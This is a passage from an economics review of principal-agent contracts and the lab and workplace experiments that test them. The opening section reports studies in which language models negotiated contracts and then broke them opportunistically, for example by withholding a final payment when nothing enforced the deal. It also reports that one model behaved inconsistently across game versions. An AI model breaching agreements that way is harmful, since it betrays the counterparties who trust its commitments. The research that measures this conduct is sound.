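Researchers have also put language models in the roles of principal and agent. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had three models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, negotiate a catering contract in ordinary prose and then carry it out over eleven weeks. In some weeks the customer paid, and in others the supplier bought ingredients and delivered meals. Prices, spoilage and lost deliveries varied randomly. Only the supplier could see its costs and stocks, and no court enforced the agreement.

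The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When chance played no part, their contracts were close to the best available. When chance played a large part, only three of the nine model pairings in one environment agreed on terms that benefited both sides on average. None of the contracts specified what would happen if a delivery fell short, unless the researchers told the models to include such clauses.

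To test contract performance separately, Sajja and colleagues gave each model ready-made contracts and a computed opponent, for 4,860 games in all. One kind of opponent honored the contract as long as the model did. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90 percent of its games against that opponent, typically by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived. Its average payoff was 366, compared with 344 for a computed customer that honored the contract. Among suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 42 percent of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29 percent and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16 percent. Contracts that were easier to fulfill did not lead to fewer breaches.

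The standard model assumes that the customer, who pays, honors the contract. The researchers had told the models only to maximize their own payoff, and skipping the last payment serves that goal in a single deal without enforcement. When the researchers added an instruction not to breach first, or said that the parties would deal with each other again, the breach rate fell to between 3 and 13 percent. The models' payoffs also fell, and as suppliers they earned well below the computed benchmark.

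In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested incentives more directly. A model could either answer its own question for a certain payoff of 0.35 or pay a fee to uncover a hazard that threatened its partner. If it uncovered the hazard, the team succeeded and the model received a share of a prize worth 1. Helping therefore gave the model a higher payoff only if the share exceeded 0.35 plus the fee. Malenfant varied the share and tested nine fee levels, with 3,015 decisions per model.

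GPT-5.6 Sol's choices switched almost exactly where the theory predicts, with an average error of 0.013 in the share. It never helped when helping was worth 0.05 less than the alternative and always helped when it was worth 0.05 more. In the logit model of random mistakes, choices this sharp would require noise below about 0.01. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched close to the predicted point. But Opus 4.8 helped in 46 percent of the decisions in which helping lowered its own payoff, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 98 percent, although both identified the better-paying option every time. Some of their written explanations acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first.

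Fable 5's generosity did not carry over to a version of the game with unscripted partners. It helped in 56 percent of cases with no fee but in 6 percent at a fee of 0.15, well below the fee at which both sides would have done better by looking after themselves. A principal who had watched the model in one version would have predicted its behavior in the other badly.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found that models without special training cooperated too much in standard economic games and responded little to incentives. Further training on examples of optimal play brought their choices into line with the preferences the researchers had specified. This result and the effect of the added instructions in the catering games suggest that a model's response to a contract depends heavily on its training and its prompt.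 Developers and users can change both, whereas an employer has to take an employee's preferences largely as they are.

### Whether models can stand in for people

Offers of money seem to have no effect on how well models perform. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure effort in people, with 20 runs per model and task. Some prompts promised payment for each correct answer, some told the model to behave like a human participant, and some did both. None of these prompts made a detectable difference. The models were already perfect at addition, so pay could not have helped there, but it also did not help on harder tasks, where they solved only a quarter of the Sudoku puzzles and miscounted the zeros in most tables. However, the study capped the length of every response, which left the models little room to try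 harder. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) adds that a contract is an incentive only if the agent can do something differently in response.

The students in the Tilburg experiment with lottery pay also added numbers, but the work tired them and they were paid real money. A model that is promised a bonus gets no money and does not tire, so the main quantities in the theory, the cost of effort and the value of pay, are only numbers in its instructions.

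Models show some human biases. According to a review by Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, their choices generally fall between human error and textbook rationality. Some are loss averse, to varying degrees, and models are more easily swayed than people by small changes in how a choice is presented. They also vary less than people do, so 20 runs of one model are not equivalent to a sample of 20 workers. Models do not necessarily learn as people do, either. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) gave models and 110 paid participants the same kind of task, 100 rounds of choosing between options and seeing the results, and found that the models showed human biases but learned differently.

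Tests with AI models are better suited to examining contracts than to predicting how workers will behave. A model that closely follows its stated payoffs, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Malenfant's game, can reveal a loophole such as an unsecured final payment. But its behavior does not show how many employees would use the loophole, or whether a bonus would make them work harder.

The similarity between models and people also creates a problem for experiments on people. In the tests by Belotti and colleagues, the best models got 82.5 percent of answers right, and all 20 runs of a task cost less than 25 cents, far less than a participant would earn for the same work. In an unsupervised online study that pays by results, some of the measured "effort" may therefore come from a participant's chatbot. Supervised laboratory sessions largely avoid this.

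## Laboratory experiments with human principals and agents

In a laboratory, economists can observe the agent's action even when the principal cannot. Company records rarely show how hard anyone worked, and Hoppe and Schmitz (2018) point out in *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility* that this makes theories of hidden action very hard to test outside the laboratory. In a typical session, the experimenter randomly assigns people to be principals or agents, pairs them anonymously and pays them in cash according to their results.

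Laboratory experiments use either real or chosen effort. In a real-effort experiment, the agent does a task such as adding numbers, and only he knows how tiresome he finds it. In a chosen-effort experiment, he picks an option from a list that states its cost in money, and a computer draws the outcome with known odds. Chosen effort is more artificial, but it lets the experimenter calculate the optimal contract and compare it with what people do. If the results differ from the theory, either the agents responded to a contract unexpectedly or the principals did not offer the predicted contract.

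### A direct test

Hoppe and Schmitz recruited 754 students at the University of Cologne, and each pair of principal and agent met only once. The pair first bargained over a contract by exchanging offers, and each person got 5 if they could not agree. If they agreed, the agent could roll a die at a cost of 4. The project succeeded if he rolled anything but a 1, and failed if he rolled a 1 or did not roll. It was worth 26 to the principal if it succeeded and 14 if it failed.

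Rolling is worthwhile for the agent if his wage for success exceeds his wage for failure by at least 4.8, because 5/6 × 4.8 = 4. The theory predicts that pairs will agree on such a contract and that the agent will roll. In some sessions only the principal learned whether the project had succeeded, so the wage could not depend on it. For these sessions the theory predicts a flat wage of 7 and no roll. Hoppe and Schmitz also ran benchmark sessions in which the contract could require the agent to roll. The table gives the share of pairs in which the agent rolled.

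| | Wage can depend on the outcome | Wage cannot depend on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden action, no messages | 61% | 6% |
| Hidden action, with messages | 81% | 40% |
| Enforceable action, no messages | 81% | 70% |
| Enforceable action, with messages | 87% | 65% |

The theory correctly predicts the most common choice in all eight cases. In the benchmark, where the contract could require a roll, about a fifth of the pairs still went without one, so hidden action explains only 20 of the 39 percentage points by which the first cell falls short of the prediction.

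The agents followed their incentives closely. When the wage could depend on the outcome and the action was hidden, they rolled under 65 of the 73 contracts that met the incentive constraint and under one of the 17 that did not.

This was an easier test than the running example, because the two sides shared the surplus and the contract did not have to leave the agent indifferent. When the contract could require a roll, most pairs that chose a roll agreed on wages of 9 for failure and 15 for success. Under hidden action without messages, the most common wages were 7 and 15. The agent gains 1 by rolling under the 9 and 15 contract and 2.67 under the 7 and 15 contract. If he doesn't roll, the principal keeps 5 under the former and 7 under the latter. Hoppe and Schmitz attribute the change in wages to the principal's doubt about whether the agent has understood his own interest. When agents could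 write that they would gain by rolling, 9 and 15 were again the most common wages. Without messages, many pairs thus included the kind of safety margin called for in the models of small mistakes.

### Agents who are exactly indifferent

Classical theory assumes that an indifferent agent does what the principal wants. Flannery and Roberts (2019), in *The Effect of Contract Structure and Intentions on Agent Effort*, ran an experiment that tests this assumption, though they designed it for another purpose. In it, 138 students at Missouri State University played eight paid rounds. Low, medium and high outcomes were worth 12, 36 and 48 to the principal. Working cost the agent 12 and turned a three-quarters chance of the low outcome into a three-quarters chance of the medium one. The high outcome had a probability of one quarter either way.

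The principal ranked five contracts, and a higher rank made a contract more likely to apply. The agent chose his effort for each contract before he knew which one would apply. The table covers the 31 pairs in which the agent could not see the principal's ranking. The last column combines the agents' choices with the principal's payoffs.

| Payments for low, medium and high | Agent's expected gain from working | Share who worked | Principal's average profit |
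|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 16, 20) | 0 | 77% | 20.6 |
| (2, 18, 14) | 0 | 63% | 19.8 |
| (6, 14, 22) | −6 | 35% | 15.2 |
| (12, 12, 12) | −12 | 11% | 11.0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | −12 | 10% | 22.8 |

Money clearly mattered most, but agents did not switch sharply between working and not working when the gain from working crossed zero. A logit model with a noise level of 5.5 predicts that 50, 25 and 10 percent of agents work when the gain is 0, −6 and −12, and the actual figures are higher in the first two cases. Most indifferent agents worked, as the principal wanted, but about three in ten did not. The flat wage of 12 fully covered the cost of working but got no more effort than paying nothing.

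Flannery and Roberts conclude that agents prefer pay that rises with results, because more of them worked under (0, 16, 20) than under (2, 18, 14), which has the same average pay. Risk could also explain the difference. An agent who does not work gets 0 or 20 under the first contract and 2 or 14 under the second. If he works, his two possible payments differ by only 4 under either contract. Working therefore reduces risk more under the first contract, which would give agents who dislike risk or losses a stronger reason to work.

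In the experiment, the principal did best by paying nothing. In theory, the contract (0, 16, 20) earns the principal slightly more than paying nothing, 22 against 21, but that advantage disappears if even a few agents who are indifferent between working and not working choose not to work. The menu also left out the optimal contract, (0, 16, 0). The high outcome is no evidence of effort, so paying for it adds no incentive to work. The optimal contract would earn the principal 27 from an agent who worked and 21 from one who did not, and it would have beaten paying nothing if more than three agents in ten had worked. The experiment cannot show whether that many would have worked under a contract that pays them nothing for the best outcome.

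### Principals who depart from the theory

In the game Keser and Willinger studied, the principals departed from the theory by following three rules. They paid the agent at least as much for the better outcome as for the worse one, did not expose him to a loss, and did not let him earn more than they did.

These rules would exclude hard work in the running example. Hard work costs the agent 2, so he avoids any risk of a loss only if the middle and top outcomes both pay at least 2. The top outcome must also pay 3 more than the middle one. The cheapest such contract, (0, 2, 5), gives him 2.5 after costs and leaves the principal 1.5, which breaks the third rule. She would have to accept ordinary effort, which earns her at most 3 instead of 3.5.

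In Flannery and Roberts's experiment, principals expected agents to work out of gratitude for a generous contract, but most did not. When agents could see the ranking, principals ranked the generous contract (6, 14, 22) first 34 percent of the time, more often than any other, but only 31 percent of agents worked under it. Every principal had played the agent's part in practice rounds and had made much the same choices as the agents did later, but they did not apply that experience when they ranked the contracts.

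Principals can also ask for too much. In Fehr, Klein and Schmidt's *Fairness and Contract Design* (2005), students in Munich played ten rounds, each with a new partner. The agent chose an effort from 1 to 10, which earned the principal 10 per unit and cost the agent between 0 and 20. The principal saw the effort but could enforce a demand only by paying 10 for an inspection, which gave her a one-third chance of proving that the agent had fallen short and fining him up to 13. The maximum expected fine of 4.33 is enough to enforce an effort of 4, which costs the agent 4. With a wage of 4, the principal should therefore earn 40 − 4 − 10 = 26.

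In the first sessions, principals could choose between an inspection contract and a fixed wage based on trust. They offered inspection contracts in 135 of 195 cases, but 79 of those demanded more effort than the fine could enforce. Agents responded to most of these with the minimum effort, and the principals lost 7.6 on average. Principals earned 8.6 from contracts with enforceable demands, still far below 26, because they paid more than they had to, agents rejected some offers, and agents shirked under 12 of the 47 contracts they accepted. The principals did learn, and the share of inspection contracts with enforceable demands rose from 10 percent in the first round to 64 percent in the last.

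### Fairness and reciprocity

Fehr and colleagues then gave other principals a third option, which was to announce a bonus for good work that they were free not to pay once the work was done. A selfish principal would never pay, and an agent who expected this would do the minimum. Yet 202 of the 230 offers were bonus contracts. These earned the principals 27 on average, while inspection contracts lost them 9. Most of those inspection contracts again demanded too much, but even the well-designed ones in the earlier sessions had earned only a third as much as the bonus contracts. Agents also earned more, 17.8 instead of 14.4.

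Economists explain such results by fairness, a concern for how payoffs compare, and reciprocity, the wish to return kindness or unkindness. The most common formula for fairness comes from a theory of inequity aversion that Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999:

U = own payoff − α · max(other's payoff − own payoff, 0) − β · max(own payoff − other's payoff, 0).

Here α measures how much a person dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. This α is unrelated to the share in a linear contract. In *Supplement to "Fairness and Contract Design"*, Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2007) analyze the experiment by assuming only two types of people: selfish ones with α = β = 0 and fair ones who dislike inequity.

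Suppose the principal pays a wage of 15 and the agent chooses an effort of 7, which costs him 10. This leaves her with 55 and him with 5. Each unit of bonus costs her 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so she pays a bonus if β is above 1/2, and she stops at 25, when both have 30. To keep the split even, she must raise the bonus by about 6 for each further unit of effort. If half the principals behaved like this and the rest paid nothing, the average bonus would rise by about 3 per unit of effort. Fehr and colleagues measured 2.86. The scheme depends on having enough fair principals to make bonuses rise with effort, but even a selfish agent who expected this increase would choose 7, because each unit of effort up to 7 costs him at most 2.

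A fixed wage relies on the agent's fairness instead, and it failed because an extra 10 in wages raised effort by only 0.4, worth 4 to the principal. The formula also explains this result. If she pays a wage of 20, an agent with typical values of α = 0.85 and β = 0.32 chooses an effort of 3, which earns her 10, while a selfish agent chooses 1, which loses her 10. Fehr and colleagues conclude that the person with less at stake should be the first to trust.

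Fairness in this sense departs from self-interest, not from rationality. A fair agent can understand the contract, know the odds and choose the action he likes best, and the two-step method still finds the best contract to offer him once his incentive constraint includes the principal's payoff. But the optimal contract for a selfish agent can fail badly with a fair one. Under (0, 0, 3) in the running example, hard work gives the agent 0.5 and the principal 3.5. If the agent compares expected payoffs and α is 0.85, hard work is worth 0.5 − 0.85 × 3 = −2.05 to him and ordinary effort is worth −1.2, so he does nothing. The loss from reuse is the entire 3.5. With a top payment of 3.94, he works hard and the principal keeps 2.71, so the cost of robustness is only 0.79.

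The success of voluntary bonuses depends on how good the alternative is. Karakostas, Sonntag and Zizzo (2015), in *Contract Choice*, replaced the inspection contract with an enforceable share of revenue. In an experiment with 144 students at the University of East Anglia, principals chose the revenue share 75 percent of the time, the voluntary bonus 21 percent and the fixed wage 4 percent. Average effort, on a scale from 0 to 20, was 16.2 under the revenue share, 10.1 under the bonus and 4.9 under the fixed wage. In 81 percent of the bonus contracts, the principal paid less than she had announced.

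Karakostas and colleagues suspect that the threat of a fine had signaled distrust in the earlier experiment. A simpler reason is that the two enforceable contracts differed in how much effort they could induce. The inspection contract could enforce an effort of only 4 out of 10 and secure about a third of the possible surplus, whereas a share of 27 percent could get the maximum effort from a selfish agent. An agent with α = 1 would need 52 percent, because when his share is small, working widens the gap between his earnings and the principal's. Principals offered 38 percent on average.

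The principal could observe the agent's effort in both of these experiments, and fairness has much less effect when she cannot. In Hoppe and Schmitz's sessions with hidden actions and flat wages, only 3 of 47 agents rolled the die when the pair could not exchange messages. Messages raised the number to 19 of 48 and led to higher wages. About two thirds of the chats contained a promise in pairs where the agent rolled, compared with 2 percent in the other pairs. The comparison between sessions shows that messages led more agents to roll, but the promises may have come mainly from agents who meant to roll anyway. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that agents feel guilty about breaking their word. In Erlei's hidden-action experiment, adding a concern for other people's payoffs did not improve a model of random mistakes, which also suggests that fairness matters less when the principal cannot observe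 effort.

### Breaking an agreement

Fischer and Grosch (2025), in *Contract breach with overconfident expectations*, studied agreements that nobody enforces, in sessions with students in two Ghanaian cities in late 2016. A seller, the agent, solved puzzles, and each correct answer counted as one good. He then estimated how many he had solved and promised some of the goods to a buyer. If the buyer invested 4 cedis, he could sell each good to her for 1 cedi or elsewhere for 2.50.

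A selfish seller would take the buyer's investment and sell everything elsewhere. Of the 172 sellers, 82 delivered exactly what they owed, 15 more and 75 less. Sellers who had produced too little to keep their promise counted as compliant if they delivered everything they had. Two thirds of all sellers had overestimated their output, and 54 percent of them broke the agreement, compared with 21 percent of the others.

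Fischer and Grosch attribute the difference to loss aversion. Suppose a seller thinks he has produced 15 goods, promises 10 and turns out to have produced 12. He expected to earn 10 + 5 × 2.50 = 22.50 cedis but will earn only 15 if he keeps his word. If he sells five of the promised goods elsewhere, he earns exactly 22.50. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, the reference point is a rational expectation, but here it is a mistaken one. Consistent with this explanation, overconfidence was associated with more frequent breaches only among sellers who had shown loss aversion in an earlier choice between gambles.

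To test for cause and effect, Fischer and Grosch asked some sellers whether they had produced more than 20 goods, which hardly anyone had. The question raised the sellers' estimates by about 3 goods, and each good of overestimation led them to withhold about 0.4 more goods from the buyer. The evidence that disappointment was the cause is weaker, because sellers could not promise more goods than they estimated, so a higher estimate let them promise more as well as expect more. Overconfident sellers still broke their agreements more often than other sellers who had promised the same amount. Among those who broke them, greater overconfidence alone was not associated with larger breaches, though this comparison covers only 75 people.

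The result complicates the models in which a principal profits from an agent's optimism. Those models assume that the agent keeps to the contract after he learns that it pays less than he expected. If nobody can enforce the contract, the principal may lose that profit when the agent is due to deliver.

### Small sums, short sessions and students

Subjects in most of these experiments earned little. Hoppe and Schmitz's students took home 13 euros on average, and the Munich students about 22 euros for more than two hours. Only the subjects in Ghana earned sums that were large for them, about a sixth of their average monthly disposable income. A classical risk-averse person is almost indifferent to risk over a few euros, so experiments with such small stakes cannot test the trade-off between risk and incentives well. Subjects were still cautious, though. When Hoppe and Schmitz's principals had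 to bear all the risk of a contract that required a roll, the most common wage was 12, although an equal split required 14.

The sessions were also short, which probably matters more for principals than for agents. Flannery and Roberts found no trend in what the agents did over eight rounds, while the principals gradually ranked the worst contracts lower. The principals in Fehr and colleagues' study also improved with practice. Employers who have used a pay scheme for years may make fewer mistakes than students who have used one for an hour, although Flannery and Roberts leave open whether real managers would do better.

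The most important limit on the finding that agents follow their incentives is that the subjects understood their contracts, and many employees may not understand theirs. In a chosen-effort experiment, the experimenters tell the agent exactly what each action costs and how likely each outcome is, so he cannot misjudge his own abilities or tire of the work. The contracts consist of two or three numbers, far simpler than the pay schemes that economists have tested online and in workplaces. The experimenters also quizzed their subjects or had them solve exercises before the session to make sure that they understood the rules.

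## Workplace experiments

Laboratory experimenters quiz participants on the pay scheme, but few employers do, so economists have also run experiments in firms. They randomly assign employees to different schemes and compare the groups' output in their normal jobs. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in other respects, so any difference in output larger than chance would produce comes from the scheme.

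Some of these trials test whether workers respond to consequences of a pay scheme that they have to work out themselves. Others test whether the same money motivates them more when they stand to lose it.

### The ratchet effect

In *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality, and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2025) call a feature of a pay scheme opaque if workers do not take it into account. They studied a warehouse whose staff collect products for online orders. Staff scan every item, so the firm knows how fast each person works, unlike the principal in the standard model. The firm is less sure how hard the work is. It divides the warehouse into 75 areas, sets a target speed for each, and pays a weekly bonus that rises with the ratio of a worker's speed to the target.

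New machines and products keep changing the difficulty of each task. Employers can easily update targets by basing them on how fast people work now, but this gives workers a reason to slow down. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose a worker earns a bonus in each of two periods equal to 100 times his speed divided by that period's target. The first target is 100, and the second is the average of 100 and his first-period speed. He can work at a speed of 90 or 100, and the faster pace costs him 7 more in effort per period.

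| | Fast in both periods | Slow, then fast |
|---|---|---|
| First bonus | 100 | 90 |
| Second target | 100 | 95 |
| Second bonus | 100 | 105.3 |
| Cost of the faster pace | 14 | 7 |
| Bonuses minus cost | 186 | 188.3 |

If the target stayed at 100, the faster pace would earn him 10 more per period for 7 of effort, and he would always work fast. With the moving target, working fast in the first period also costs him 5.3 in the second. A rational worker therefore holds back at first and speeds up in the last period, when his pace no longer affects a later target.

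### Two trials in a warehouse

Workers at this warehouse do respond to money. The firm initially paid only an hourly wage. When it added the bonus, with fixed targets, output per hour rose by 12.5 percent relative to another of its warehouses, where the incentive scheme did not change. Workers' pay rose by about 10 percent. The firm chose when and where to introduce the bonus, so assignment was not random, but output at the two sites had moved in parallel before.

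The firm then wanted targets that adjusted to workers' speed, and it let the researchers test them. For 40 weeks, Abeler and colleagues randomly divided each week's new hires into two groups. The main period of interest was the fourth to sixth weeks on the job, when 1,294 of the 1,515 people assigned worked. Both groups faced the same fixed targets in that period. The treatment group knew that their targets for weeks 7 to 9 would be the average of their own current speed and that of experienced workers, as in the example, while the control group knew that theirs would not depend on their speed.

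The treatment group worked 0.1 percent more slowly, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.2 percent slower to 1.0 percent faster, so the trial found no sign that workers held back. Even the workers who stayed through week 9, who had the most to gain, slowed by only 0.5 percent in week 6, which could also be due to chance.

To judge whether this response was too small, the researchers needed to know how much a rational worker would slow down. In their model, a worker's effort depends on the cost of effort, the bonus, and other reasons to work, such as pride or fear of dismissal. They fitted the model to how much the bonus had raised the output of similar workers and how fast the treatment group worked in weeks 7 to 9. These two facts cannot determine the model's three unknown quantities, so the researchers tried a wide range of combinations that fit both. The smallest predicted slowdown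 was about 5.5 percent, which the published version reports as at least 5 percent.

The combinations that best match outside estimates of how strongly effort responds to pay predict a slowdown of about 70 percent. The bonus starts only above a minimum output, so a worker already below it loses no pay by slowing further. If workers would never risk slowing by more than 20 percent, the smallest predicted slowdown is 2.3 percent. If they care much less about the future, it is about 3 percent. Both figures are outside the trial's confidence interval.

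Fear of dismissal is an unlikely explanation, because the firm dismissed about 0.2 percent of its workers per month, mostly over attendance, and offered extra training to those more than 30 percent slower than average.

Abeler and colleagues had already run a longer trial with the whole workforce. They assigned 1,447 workers to a treatment or control group, and 1,338 started. For ten months, the treatment group's average speed on each task set everyone's next target, while the control group's speed had no effect. The treatment group worked 1.0 percent more slowly, with a confidence interval from 2.1 percent slower to 0.2 percent faster. Abeler and colleagues report that the gap grew to 1.3 percent by the end, but the increase could be due to chance.

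This longer trial is weaker evidence that workers misunderstood the scheme. A rational worker who shares a target with a hundred others barely affects it, so he has little reason to hold back. In the smallest groups, where about five people set the target, the treatment group slowed by about 2 percent. The researchers could not work out a rational benchmark for this trial, because each worker's best speed depends on what he expects the others to do.

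### Why workers did not slow down

After the longer trial, the researchers invited the warehouse staff to an online test to find out whether they had noticed the ratchet. About 430 took part. They clicked a button as often as they could in periods of 90 seconds, and earned a bonus based on the ratio of their clicks to a target. The test was short, and the researchers ran it themselves and promised not to show the firm anyone's results. This ruled out impatience and fear of dismissal as reasons for workers not to hold back.

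One group worked under a copy of the scheme from the trial with new hires. Another had a simpler scheme with a fixed target, in which the researchers subtracted the first period's bonus from the second's. In the periods when they had an incentive to hold back, workers under the simple scheme made 338 clicks, close to the model's prediction of 347. Workers under the copied scheme, which was more complex, made 441, while a rational worker would have made at most about 400. Workers with no reason to hold back made 472.

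The researchers also asked everyone how to earn the most money over two periods. In their answers, 19 percent of people under the complex scheme and 44 percent under the simple scheme showed some awareness of the reason to hold back. Many of the others gave advice such as "Click fast!" Most of the workers under the complex scheme had worked with moving targets in the warehouse for up to ten months, but they had not learned from this to see the problem.

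The two schemes differ both in clarity and in what a rational worker would do. The researchers therefore repeated the test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and added a pay rate so they could determine all three unknown quantities in the model. They also built the complex scheme from the simple one in steps. Participants with a fixed target and no reason to hold back made 491 clicks.

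| Scheme | Clicks a rational worker would make | Actual clicks | Share of the rational slowdown | Participants who mentioned the reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: first bonus subtracted from the second | 204 | 211 | 98% | 80% |
| Same, with small random changes in the target | 204 | 247 | 85% | 71% |
| Same, but fast work raises the next target instead | 0 | 362 | 26% | 58% |
| Complex: same, with the effect not stated in money | 0 | 425 | 13% | 40% |

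Each step made participants less likely to hold back. The biggest change came when fast work raised the next target instead of directly reducing the next bonus. A participant then had to work out how his current speed would affect his reward for working fast later. Difficult wording does not explain the pattern, since the simple scheme's instructions required a slightly higher reading level than the complex scheme's.

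### How much opacity it takes

The table's fourth column shows one of Abeler and colleagues' two measures of opacity. It divides the actual slowdown by that of a fully rational worker, so 100 percent means the scheme is transparent and 0 means the feature is completely opaque.

The other measure, ψ, is the weight a worker gives to the effect of today's speed on tomorrow's pay, from 0 if the worker ignores the effect to 1 if the worker takes it fully into account. The value of ψ that best reproduces the observed speed is 0 for the new hires in the warehouse and 1 for the simple scheme. For the complex scheme, it is between 0.44 and 0.8 among warehouse workers and 0.85 on Mechanical Turk.

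The Mechanical Turk participants thus behaved as if they saw 85 percent of the future cost, yet they slowed down only 13 percent as much as rational workers would have. The worked example shows how this can happen. Working fast in the first period gains the worker 3 immediately and costs him 5.3 later, so he slows down only if he takes at least 57 percent of the later cost into account, and if he sees only half of it he works as fast as if he saw none.

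Under the complex scheme, a worker similarly has two sensible plans for the periods when holding back is worthwhile. They can click almost as fast as usual or stop clicking altogether. As ψ, the worker's level of understanding, rises, the fast plan becomes slightly slower. At around 0.85 stopping becomes the better plan, so a small increase in understanding near that point makes the worker stop clicking in those periods.

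But ψ describes a single representative worker. A group in which some workers fully understood the scheme and the rest noticed nothing could have the same average speed as one in which everyone understood most of it. Workers' answers to the strategy question suggest that they did differ in this way.

Some of the difference is associated with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions, each with an obvious but wrong answer. One asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Under the complex scheme, warehouse workers who got at most one question right did not hold back effort, while those who got two or three right did to some extent. In representative samples, 64 percent of people get at most one right.

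Years of schooling and the other reasoning tests did not predict behavior consistently. When one of several measures predicts the result, it may do so by chance, and Abeler and colleagues registered their study only in 2023, six years after the warehouse trials ended. They ran the Mechanical Turk tests partly to answer this concern, and the Cognitive Reflection Test again predicted who held back. But the researchers could not assign people their scores, so something else associated with high scores could be the cause.

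The online results also match what people did in the warehouse. Among the 79 workers who took part in the longer trial and then worked under the complex scheme online, those who noticed the ratchet online had slowed down by about 6 percent more in the warehouse than those who did not. The firm would not allow a clearer version of the scheme in the warehouse because it feared workers would slow down. The direct evidence that complexity makes the incentives harder to see therefore comes from the online experiment, where people clicked a button for 90 seconds at a time.

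### Who gains when workers overlook the ratchet

In the hidden-fee models, customers who overlook a fee pay more. The warehouse workers overlooked a reason to work less, so the firm got more output than it would have from rational workers. Abeler and colleagues estimate that the workers' loss at the given targets was at least 6 percent of an average weekly bonus.

However, a firm whose workers understood the ratchet would not have offered the same targets. A harder first target reduces what a worker can gain later by holding back now, so the firm might have raised it. Workers who misunderstood the ratchet could therefore be better off than workers who understood it but faced a harder target. The researchers simulated this by letting the firm choose the most profitable first target for workers who fully understood the scheme.

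Opacity raised both the firm's profit and the total surplus in every simulation. Its effect on workers depended on how strongly effort responds to its reward. In the simulations where effort rises by about 4 percent or more for every 10 percent rise in its reward, workers gained between 11 and 17 from opacity, on a scale where the largest weekly bonus is 54. The two studies of working hours that the researchers cite estimate this response at below 1 percent. With a response of that size, workers lost between 17 and 37 and the firm gained between 78 and 195.

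Opacity can therefore benefit both the firm and its workers, but in the researchers' preferred estimates the firm gains at the workers' expense. The simulations also assume that the firm cannot lower the hourly wage. Otherwise, it could take back whatever the workers gained.

Opacity may also affect the principal. Some managers at the firm seemed not to have considered that moving targets would give workers a reason to slow down. The scheme worked because neither the managers nor the workers had thought through its incentives.

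### Bonuses that workers can lose

Workers who fully understand a scheme may still respond to how the employer describes it. An employer can promise a bonus for reaching a target, or announce the bonus first and take it away from anyone who misses the target. The payment is the same, so a classical agent works equally hard in both cases. The loss-averse agent of Herweg and colleagues does too.

How a bonus is described matters if the description sets the agent's reference point. Suppose the bonus is 3, and the agent feels gains as strongly as money itself and losses twice as strongly. If he sees the bonus as a gain, earning it raises his utility by 6, 3 from the money and 3 from pleasure. If he already thinks of it as his, losing it lowers his utility by 9, 3 from the money and 6 from disappointment. The same bonus therefore gives him 50% more incentive when he already thinks of it as his.

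Hossain and List (2012), in *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory*, tested whether workers at a Chinese electronics manufacturer responded more to a bonus framed as a loss than to one framed as a gain. Some workers received a letter promising 80 yuan for each week they reached a production target. Others received a letter announcing a provisional bonus of 320 yuan for four weeks, which would fall by 80 yuan for each week they missed the target. Both letters raised output. Among teams, the loss letter raised it by about 1 percent more than the gain letter, and the difference lasted throughout the trial.

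A gain of 1 percent is worth having if it costs the employer nothing, but it is small next to the effect a bonus itself can have. Introducing a bonus raised output in the warehouse by 12.5 percent. The gain from loss framing also depends on the kind of incentive. In *Framing manipulations in contests*, Hong, Hossain and List (2015) returned to the Chinese manufacturer and had four pairs of identical teams compete for a weekly bonus. They described the bonus as a reward to one team in each pair and as a punishment to the other. Output was only slightly higher in the teams told about a punishment, and eight teams are too few to measure a small effect well.

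Results from schools at first seemed much stronger. *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing* (Fryer, Levitt and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in Chicago Heights, Illinois, that offered teachers bonuses of up to $8,000 based on how much their students improved. Some teachers received their bonus at the end of the year. Others received $4,000 at the start and had to pay back some or all of it if their students did not improve enough.

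Over two years, the prepaid bonus raised math scores by 0.124 standard deviations, which would move an average student from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. The ordinary bonus raised them by 0.051, which could be due to chance. But the prepaid bonus had a large effect in the first year and none in the second. Teachers with the prepaid bonus also had the money for most of a school year, so the trial changed when they were paid as well as how the bonus was described. A teacher who had already spent the $4,000 would have had to find the money for any repayment, which is a reason to work hard even for someone who is not loss averse.

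Paying bonuses in advance can also backfire. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2020) randomly varied whether 294 car dealerships received their sales bonuses before or after earning them. Prepayment lowered sales by about 5 percent, a revenue loss of $45 million over four months. They attribute the decline to gaming, meaning effort that goes into securing the bonus at the expense of sales.

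This can happen even if loss aversion works exactly as the theory predicts. Suppose a dealer can spend the last day of the month selling either three ordinary cars, which earn him 5 each, or one slow-selling model, which earns him only a bonus of 10. If he has not yet received the bonus, he sells the three cars and earns 15. If he already has it and feels its loss twice as strongly as an equal gain, keeping it is worth 20 to him, so he sells the one slow-selling car instead. Loss framing strengthens the incentive to reach the target, so the principal may end up with less if the target is a poor measure of what she wants.

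### Why laboratories find larger effects

*A Reassessment of the Potential for Loss-Framed Incentive Contracts to Increase Productivity* (Ferraro and Tracy, 2022) combines the results of earlier experiments. It expresses each effect in standard deviations of productivity to allow comparison between different kinds of work.

| Evidence | Effect of loss framing on productivity, compared with gain framing |
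|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments | +0.33 standard deviations |
| Field experiments | +0.02 standard deviations |
| All experiments together | +0.16 standard deviations |
| Ferraro and Tracy's own laboratory experiment | +0.12 standard deviations |

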